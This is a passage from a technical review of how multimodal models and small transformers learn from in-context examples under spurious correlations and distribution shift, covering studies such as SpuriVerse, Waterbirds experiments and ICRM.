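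Without using examples, Alzahrani and colleagues strengthened models' attention to the parts to be counted. This added only 3.3 points on altered images, even when they chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Their images and models differ from those in the October study, so comparing the results doesn't show that examples work better.

### When the model lacks the skill

If examples only change how a model answers, they should not help it do something it can't do. The gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. The researchers also tested counts from 8 to 16 on plain shapes, where expectations about animals could not affect the answer. Examples helped for some counts and not others, and accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes fell below the zero-shot level. Some of this variation could be chance, since there were only 50 images per count, but the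 examples did not reliably improve accuracy.

Poor counting does not explain all the remaining errors. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B counted up to eight circles with 93.8% accuracy, but with 16 examples it reached only 35.8% on the altered animals. Either the association learned in training was still strong, or legs are much harder to count than circles. Gemma-4 31B reached 70.1% on the same animals, so the images contained enough information for many more correct answers.

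Examples also improved accuracy when the prompt stated the misleading expectation outright. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's zero-shot accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, accuracy rose to 51.0% with the sentence and 53.7% without it.

### Misleading features in everyday photographs

A six-legged dog is rare outside a laboratory test, but a person may well carry an umbrella in sunshine. The spurious correlations in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* are of this second kind. Its researchers built the set in five steps:

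1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o blamed a misleading feature for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
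5. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

On the 124 original photographs, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best score was 37.9% in the paper's results table, slightly above the figure in its abstract. The scores are low partly because the set consists of questions that a strong model had already failed. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on the new pictures with the same features, up from 15.3% but still far below its 82.7% on ordinary questions.

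The last step is also a loose filter, so some of the 124 features may not mislead models at all. A model that got half of the pictures right with or without the feature would show a 30-point gap in the expected direction 13% of the time by chance. At least one of three such models would do so about a third of the time.

The researchers tried two prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other warned that features in the image might be misleading and told the model to describe them before answering without them. They also fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on cases with other misleading features. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original photographs and on ordinary questions. The fine-tuning results are averages over five ways of dividing the cases, and have their own baseline:

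| Method | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 35.5 | 69.6 | 37.9 | 70.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 33.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 74.7 |
| Warning | 50.0 | 69.4 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| No fine-tuning | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Fine-tuning, original photographs | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuning, generated pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
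| Fine-tuning, generated and ordinary | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The warning added about 14 points for both open models and 26 for GPT-4o, with almost no loss on ordinary questions. These gains are much larger than the 4.3 points from the warning about altered images. Asking the model to name the misleading features first may explain some of the difference, though the questions and models also differ.

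Fine-tuning on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on features that were not in the fine-tuning data, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. The researchers conclude that models rely on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. This is plausible, because a shortcut such as inferring rain from an umbrella usually gives the right answer.

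The models could also have learned the cruder rule of rejecting the most obvious answer. This rule helps on every generated training picture, because the answer that the prominent feature suggests is always wrong. On a question with two choices, it corrects every error that the feature causes. A model that always followed it would do far worse on ordinary questions than these two did, so it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could have tested for it with pictures they already had of the same scenes without the misleading feature, but they report no results on these after fine-tuning.

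Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain. The balanced prompts in the October study follow the same principle, because their ordinary images show the model that the usual answer is sometimes right. Any harm from a prompt is limited to that prompt. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* did not test labelled examples in the prompt. Neither study compares prompting with fine-tuning on the same associations, so the available results can't show which method is better.

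### Knowing what to correct

Building a balanced prompt requires knowing which learned association is misleading and finding images that violate it. The researchers knew that animals have typical numbers of legs and could use Gemini to generate exceptions, although the annotators rejected 64% of the altered animals. A hospital usually doesn't know which associations a commercial model has learned that affect how it reads the hospital's scans. Choosing examples at random may not help, because rare exceptions are likely to be missing.

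Software can search for such associations. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a method for models that score how well an image matches a text. One model writes captions for a collection of images and another extracts the things they mention. The method then compares how often each thing appears in the best matches for a query with how often it appears overall:

difference = share of the top matches that mention it − share of all images that mention it.

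In a collection of faces, for example, one model ranked smiling faces too high for the query "good". Of 15 associations with the query "person" that could be checked on a second collection, 14 had the same direction there. Parent and colleagues also prove that, on average, errors in the captions don't reverse the direction of a difference, provided the captioning model mentions a thing more often when it is present than when it is absent. The proof assumes that the captioning model's error rates are the same among the top matches as in the whole collection.

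The method could flag the stain in the tissue patches only if a captioning model mentioned it. An association found in a matching model may also be absent from a multimodal model that writes answers, or may be present without causing errors. The method can suggest which exceptions to look for, but a user would still have to test whether they change the answers.

Two of the results above suggest that partial correction is possible without this knowledge. Examples of counted shapes helped models count animal legs, although none showed an animal with an unexpected number of legs. The warning in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also helped, although the model had to find the misleading feature itself. Each worked less well than the more specific remedy in its own study.

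### Whether this answers the claim that models only copy

Huang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that multimodal models learn from examples without ruling out shallow shortcuts. The October study rules out several such shortcuts for the large models. With balanced labels, repeating the most frequent label or the last one would give accuracy near chance. Copying from pictures of shapes would not reveal how many legs an animal has. On abstract images, 32 examples with shuffled labels cut Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, so the model was using the link between image and label. The 2B model's accuracy barely changed (63.7% and 63.4%), which fits the view that small models make little use of that link.

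In some tasks, a model could still copy labels more selectively. For a pink raven, it could find the example with the same colour and repeat its label. The study doesn't use a similarity-weighted vote among the examples as a control or report how often answers repeat a label from the prompt.

Even if the large models did not copy, these tasks did not require them to learn a new category. They had already learned the concepts of legs, colours and directions, and the examples led them to use those concepts. This is closer to what Chen and colleagues call task recognition than to task learning. A prompt might therefore stop a model from calling every unclear patch a tumour if the model can already tell tumour from normal tissue. These results give no reason to expect that a prompt would teach a model to make that distinction.

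## Training models to learn from context under shift

If a prompt mostly draws on abilities a model already has, the model's weakness under shift may come from its training rather than from in-context learning itself. Researchers can test this by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on sequences of examples and queries. The results suggest that training explains much of the weakness. But the small models became robust mainly to the kinds of variation they saw in training, and they still failed under stronger shifts.

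### Learning linear functions

The simplest experiments use numbers instead of images. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each sequence had its own task, defined by a hidden list of weights w, and each label was the weighted sum y = w · x of the numbers in an input x. The transformer had to work out the weights from the examples in the sequence. It did this about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. It also tolerated some differences between the examples and the query.

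Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, examined what happens when whole sequences differ from those in training. They first prove what an ideal model would do. If the weights follow independent standard bell curves and the labels contain noise with variance σ², the best prediction for a query x is

xᵀ(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs, y holds their labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights. The proof covers only sequences that could occur in training.

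In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on inputs of ten numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then tested them with the mean shifted to 2 or 4. At 2, the transformers' predictions worsened gradually, while those of a simpler network that treats the examples as an unordered set became erratic. At 4, neither kind of network could learn from the examples any longer. How well a network did without a shift did not predict how well it did with one.

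The failure under severe shift does not contradict the proof. A bell curve gives every value some probability, so inputs centred at 4 could in principle occur in training, and an ideal model would handle them. But such inputs typically lie about four times as far from zero as the training inputs, so in practice a network never sees one. The failure therefore comes from the trained network rather than from learning from examples in general. It also concerns the pre-training gap, because the examples and the query shift together. The closest case in tissue images is a stain that is new to the model but the same throughout the prompt.

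More varied training does not always make in-context learning robust to shift. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a simplified transformer with linear attention and finds that it tolerates several shifts but not a change in the input distribution, even if that distribution varied during training. Prompt length can matter too. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023), a transformer that matched least squares with up to 50 examples did slightly worse with 100, while a set-based network did not.

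### How varied the training tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied the training tasks must be for a transformer to generalize to tasks outside the training distribution. They kept the inputs the same and varied the tasks. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length 1, so it was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks came from a cap around one point, which they widened from 15° to 180°, where it covers the whole sphere. They tested each model on tasks at every angle from the centre of the cap.

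With caps narrower than about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. The threshold stayed near 120° for transformers with 2, 3 or 10 layers. It rose to about 135° when the labels were noisy or when the task was to choose between two classes.

The narrow-cap models show how a training prior can override examples. Without noise, ten examples are enough to determine ten weights exactly, and the prompts had 50, so a model that fails on a task outside its cap is not fully using them. The same prior helps inside the cap, where narrowly trained models beat least squares when examples were scarce.

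Goddard and colleagues emphasise that a model can generalise fully after training on only part of the task space. In ten dimensions, however, that part was a 120° cap, which covers 94% of the sphere of possible tasks. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where the threshold angle was about the same but the cap covers 75%.

The number of tasks also matters. The researchers trained 480 more models, varying the width of the cap and using between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Models with too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on many similar tasks generalised only within the cap, while those trained on many varied tasks generalised everywhere.

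Goddard and colleagues suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed because their training inputs were not varied enough. To test this, they drew the inputs, instead of the tasks, from a cap and found a similar but noisier threshold at about 105°. This result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they tested inputs in new directions, while Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested inputs much further from zero.

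These results are empirical, and the paper has no theory that predicts the threshold. Its one theoretical argument implies that a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would not generalise outside the cap, because it would rule out every task there and could at best choose the nearest task inside. The transformers generalised further because they did not match this ideal. Success outside the training tasks therefore depends on the network and how it learns, and the training objective does not guarantee it.

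### Training against a misleading feature

In these experiments, the examples and the query always follow the same rule. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder case in which the examples contain a misleading feature. It used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A fixed vision encoder, DINOv2, turned each picture into 768 numbers, and a transformer with 80 million parameters learned from two million sequences of up to 512 labelled pictures.

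In each sequence, 10% of the examples in each class had the unusual background. The test queries came equally from the four combinations of bird and background. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four.

Ordinary training had two faults. The same features meant "waterbird" in every sequence, so the transformer could memorise the task and ignore the examples. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.0% with four examples to 84.8% with 512. The training queries also followed the same correlation as the examples, so using the background was rewarded as often as in ordinary classifier training.

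Harutyunyan and colleagues made one change for each fault:

- They shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently in every sequence, though in the same way for all pictures within it. The transformer then had to use the examples to find out what the numbers meant.
- They placed a query after every example and drew these queries equally from the four groups. The loss counted only errors on the queries, so relying on the background no longer paid off. A change to the attention mechanism hid each query from the rest of the sequence, so one sequence provided practice at every prompt length.

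The table shows the percentage accuracy on the worst group with 512 examples. Waterbirds-severe is a version of Waterbirds with a strong background signal added to the features. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. GroupDRO trains a model to minimise the error on the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
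| Transformer, ordinary sequences | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Transformer, shuffled features | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 |
| Transformer, balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 |
| Transformer, both changes | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 |
| Label of the most similar example | 93.4 | 71.2 | 37.8 |
| Standard classifier | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 |

On the original Waterbirds, shuffling alone was enough, and copying the label of the most similar image worked best. DINOv2 represents objects better than backgrounds, so the background was a weak shortcut. With a stronger spurious signal, combining balanced queries with shuffling improved on shuffling alone by 12.7 points, and on CelebA by 42 points.

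The transformer had an advantage over the classifiers in this comparison. Each classifier learned only from the 512 examples in the prompt, while the transformer had already been trained on sequences from the whole training set, with balanced queries that required background labels. When GroupDRO was trained on all of Waterbirds, it reached 92.4%, about the same as the transformer. But the transformer had probably not memorised the pictures, since randomly rotating their features at test time did not change its accuracy.

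A shorter prompt of 16 Waterbirds-severe examples has only eight per class, so the 10% minority share is less than one picture and the background probably fits every label as well as the bird does. The standard classifier and GroupDRO scored below 3% on the worst group, which means they relied almost entirely on the background. The transformer scored 75.9%, so it must have learned to favor the bird during training.

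### A learned preference or a general skill

A transformer could do this in two ways. It could have learned to ignore backgrounds in particular, or to work out from any set of examples which feature is misleading. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the transformer trained on Waterbirds on other tasks, and the results point to the narrower skill:

- Swapping the two labels cost only about 5 points of worst-group accuracy, so the transformer did read the labels in the prompt.
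- On pairs of bird species with no planted correlation, it reached 99.7% with 100 examples.
- On Waterbirds-severe, it got every query right when the background followed the usual pairing and every query wrong when it didn't.
- When the examples were labelled by background and all four groups were equally common, it reached only 58.5%. It kept discounting the background even though that was now the answer.

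To teach the general skill, the researchers trained on many tasks, each with its own misleading feature. Each task used two of 191 plant and animal categories from iNaturalist. For 10% of the pictures in each class, they replaced up to 199 of the 768 numbers representing the picture with those of a picture from the other class, and they varied which numbers they replaced from sequence to sequence. Their best version also received the group of each example and sometimes had to classify a picture already in the prompt, which encourages a transformer to look up earlier labels.

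With 400 examples, this transformer classified 99.1% of the exceptions correctly on categories it had never seen. GroupDRO reached 99.0% and a standard classifier 98.4%, so the test was too easy to separate the three methods. Waterbirds is more informative because neither the birds nor the kind of misleading feature came from the training tasks. With 256 examples, the transformer's worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 89.8% for GroupDRO and 88.1% for the standard classifier.

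On Waterbirds-severe, the same transformer scored 2.3%, while GroupDRO scored 78.6%. In tests that varied the strength of the added background signal, the transformer remained robust until the signal was about 40% as large as the average picture's features. Beyond that, it was much less robust than methods that learn each task from scratch. Training on varied tasks therefore extended its robustness to a new kind of misleading feature, but only up to a certain strength. The best version also needs a background label for every example, which a user who hasn't noticed the problem can't supply.

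### Unlabelled images from the test domain

Labels in a prompt can mislead a model, but a user often has many unlabelled images from the right source. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Environment*, trained models to use these. Their method, ICRM, repeatedly picks one training domain, such as a hospital, draws t labelled images from it and minimises

Σⱼ loss( h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ ), for j = 1 to t.

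The model h predicts the label of image xⱼ after receiving the earlier images from the same domain without their labels. At test time, images from a new hospital arrive one by one, and each becomes context for those that follow.

Training a model to use context can help only if the domain adds information that the image lacks. For example, a stroke that one person writes as a 1 might be another person's 7, and other samples of the same handwriting can show which it is. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited number of context images from a training domain, an ideal model does as well as one that is given the domain's identity. The proof assumes that the context reveals the relevant properties of the domain. Without context, the ideal model makes the same predictions on the training domains as one trained in the ordinary way on all of them together.

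For new domains the conditions are stricter. Unlabelled tissue patches might form two clusters, but they don't show which cluster contains the tumours. The model has to infer that from the hospitals in its training data. In the theorem, the features of each class follow a bell curve, and a domain is described by the class proportions and the centre and spread of each curve. An optimal method exists if the new domain's description is closer to that of some training domain than to that of any training domain with its two labels swapped. A hospital that reverses a strong correlation between stain and diagnosis could violate this condition. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the optimal method.

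The experiments used image networks followed by a small transformer. The table gives average accuracy on new domains, in per cent:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Ordinary training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
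| Tiny ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 58.9 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR10-C | Image corruption | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

Handwriting recognition gives the clearest evidence that context helps. Accuracy on FEMNIST rose by 9.1 points when the model had 100 characters from the same writer as context. Accuracy was only 80.9% when the training sequences mixed several writers, so the model trained on single-writer sequences had learned to use the writer's style.

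On tumour detection, where the gain was largest, ICRM beat ordinary training by 23 points before it saw any context, and 100 patches from the new hospital lowered its accuracy slightly, so the gain did not come from context at test time. Training on sequences that mixed hospitals worked as well as training on sequences from a single hospital. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context leads the network to learn better features. They support this with a linear example in which a model trained with context does better on new domains even if it gets no context at test time. But that model receives each domain's averages directly during training, so the example may not explain the gain on tissue images. The baseline was also unstable, with a standard error of 7.8 points over three runs. Using 100 test patches to recompute an ordinary network's normalisation, a step that rescales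 its internal values, raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 89.9%, so much of the difficulty may have been a simple change in colour or contrast.

Adding labels to the context changed average accuracy by at most 0.1 points on either dataset tested, but raised accuracy for the hardest writer from 70.6% to 74.9%. These models had already learned the classes in training, so they needed the context only to adjust to a style. The experiments include no reversed correlations, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. They warn that a model could also use its context to focus on a harmful spurious feature.

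### From small models to general ones

The small models are only partly comparable to general multimodal models. They receive numbers or ready-made image features, and their labels have no meaning outside the prompt. A general model also reads words such as "tumour" and has learned from far more varied data. That variety could put it above a threshold like the one Goddard and colleagues found, at least for everyday images. But nobody knows how to measure the angle between two real tasks, and Goddard and colleagues note that similarity is hard to define beyond the linear case.

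The training faults may carry over more directly. When a model learns to continue web pages, the examples and the continuation usually come from the same page and share its accidental correlations. These pages resemble the ordinary sequences of Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which using the background helped. The resemblance would explain why training does little to teach general models to discount such features, but no one has tested this on those models.

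Some research trains larger models to use context. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* found that training on sequences of alternating images and text improves in-context learning in general multimodal models. This teaches a model to use examples, but not necessarily to resist misleading ones. Rostami's CIRCA adapter is more similar to the method of shuffled features, because its invented class names also prevent a model from answering from memory. InvariantSelectPR trains only the encoder that selects the examples.

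In robotics, *StellaVLA* put a demonstration of the same task in the model's input throughout training. Where such a demonstration was not always available, *StellaVLA* omitted it half of the time so that the model also learned to act without one. It then tested the finished model with the right demonstration, with none, and with one from a different task, which directly checks whether the model uses its context.

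A multimodal version of Harutyunyan and colleagues' method would need training prompts whose examples contain a spurious correlation that often doesn't hold for the query. For tissue patches, most of the tumour examples could come from hospital A and most of the normal ones from hospital B, with the queries split equally among the four combinations of hospital and label. The hospitals, stains and diseases would have to vary widely between prompts, or the model might learn only to ignore one stain. This training requires access to the model's weights and a record of where each image came from.
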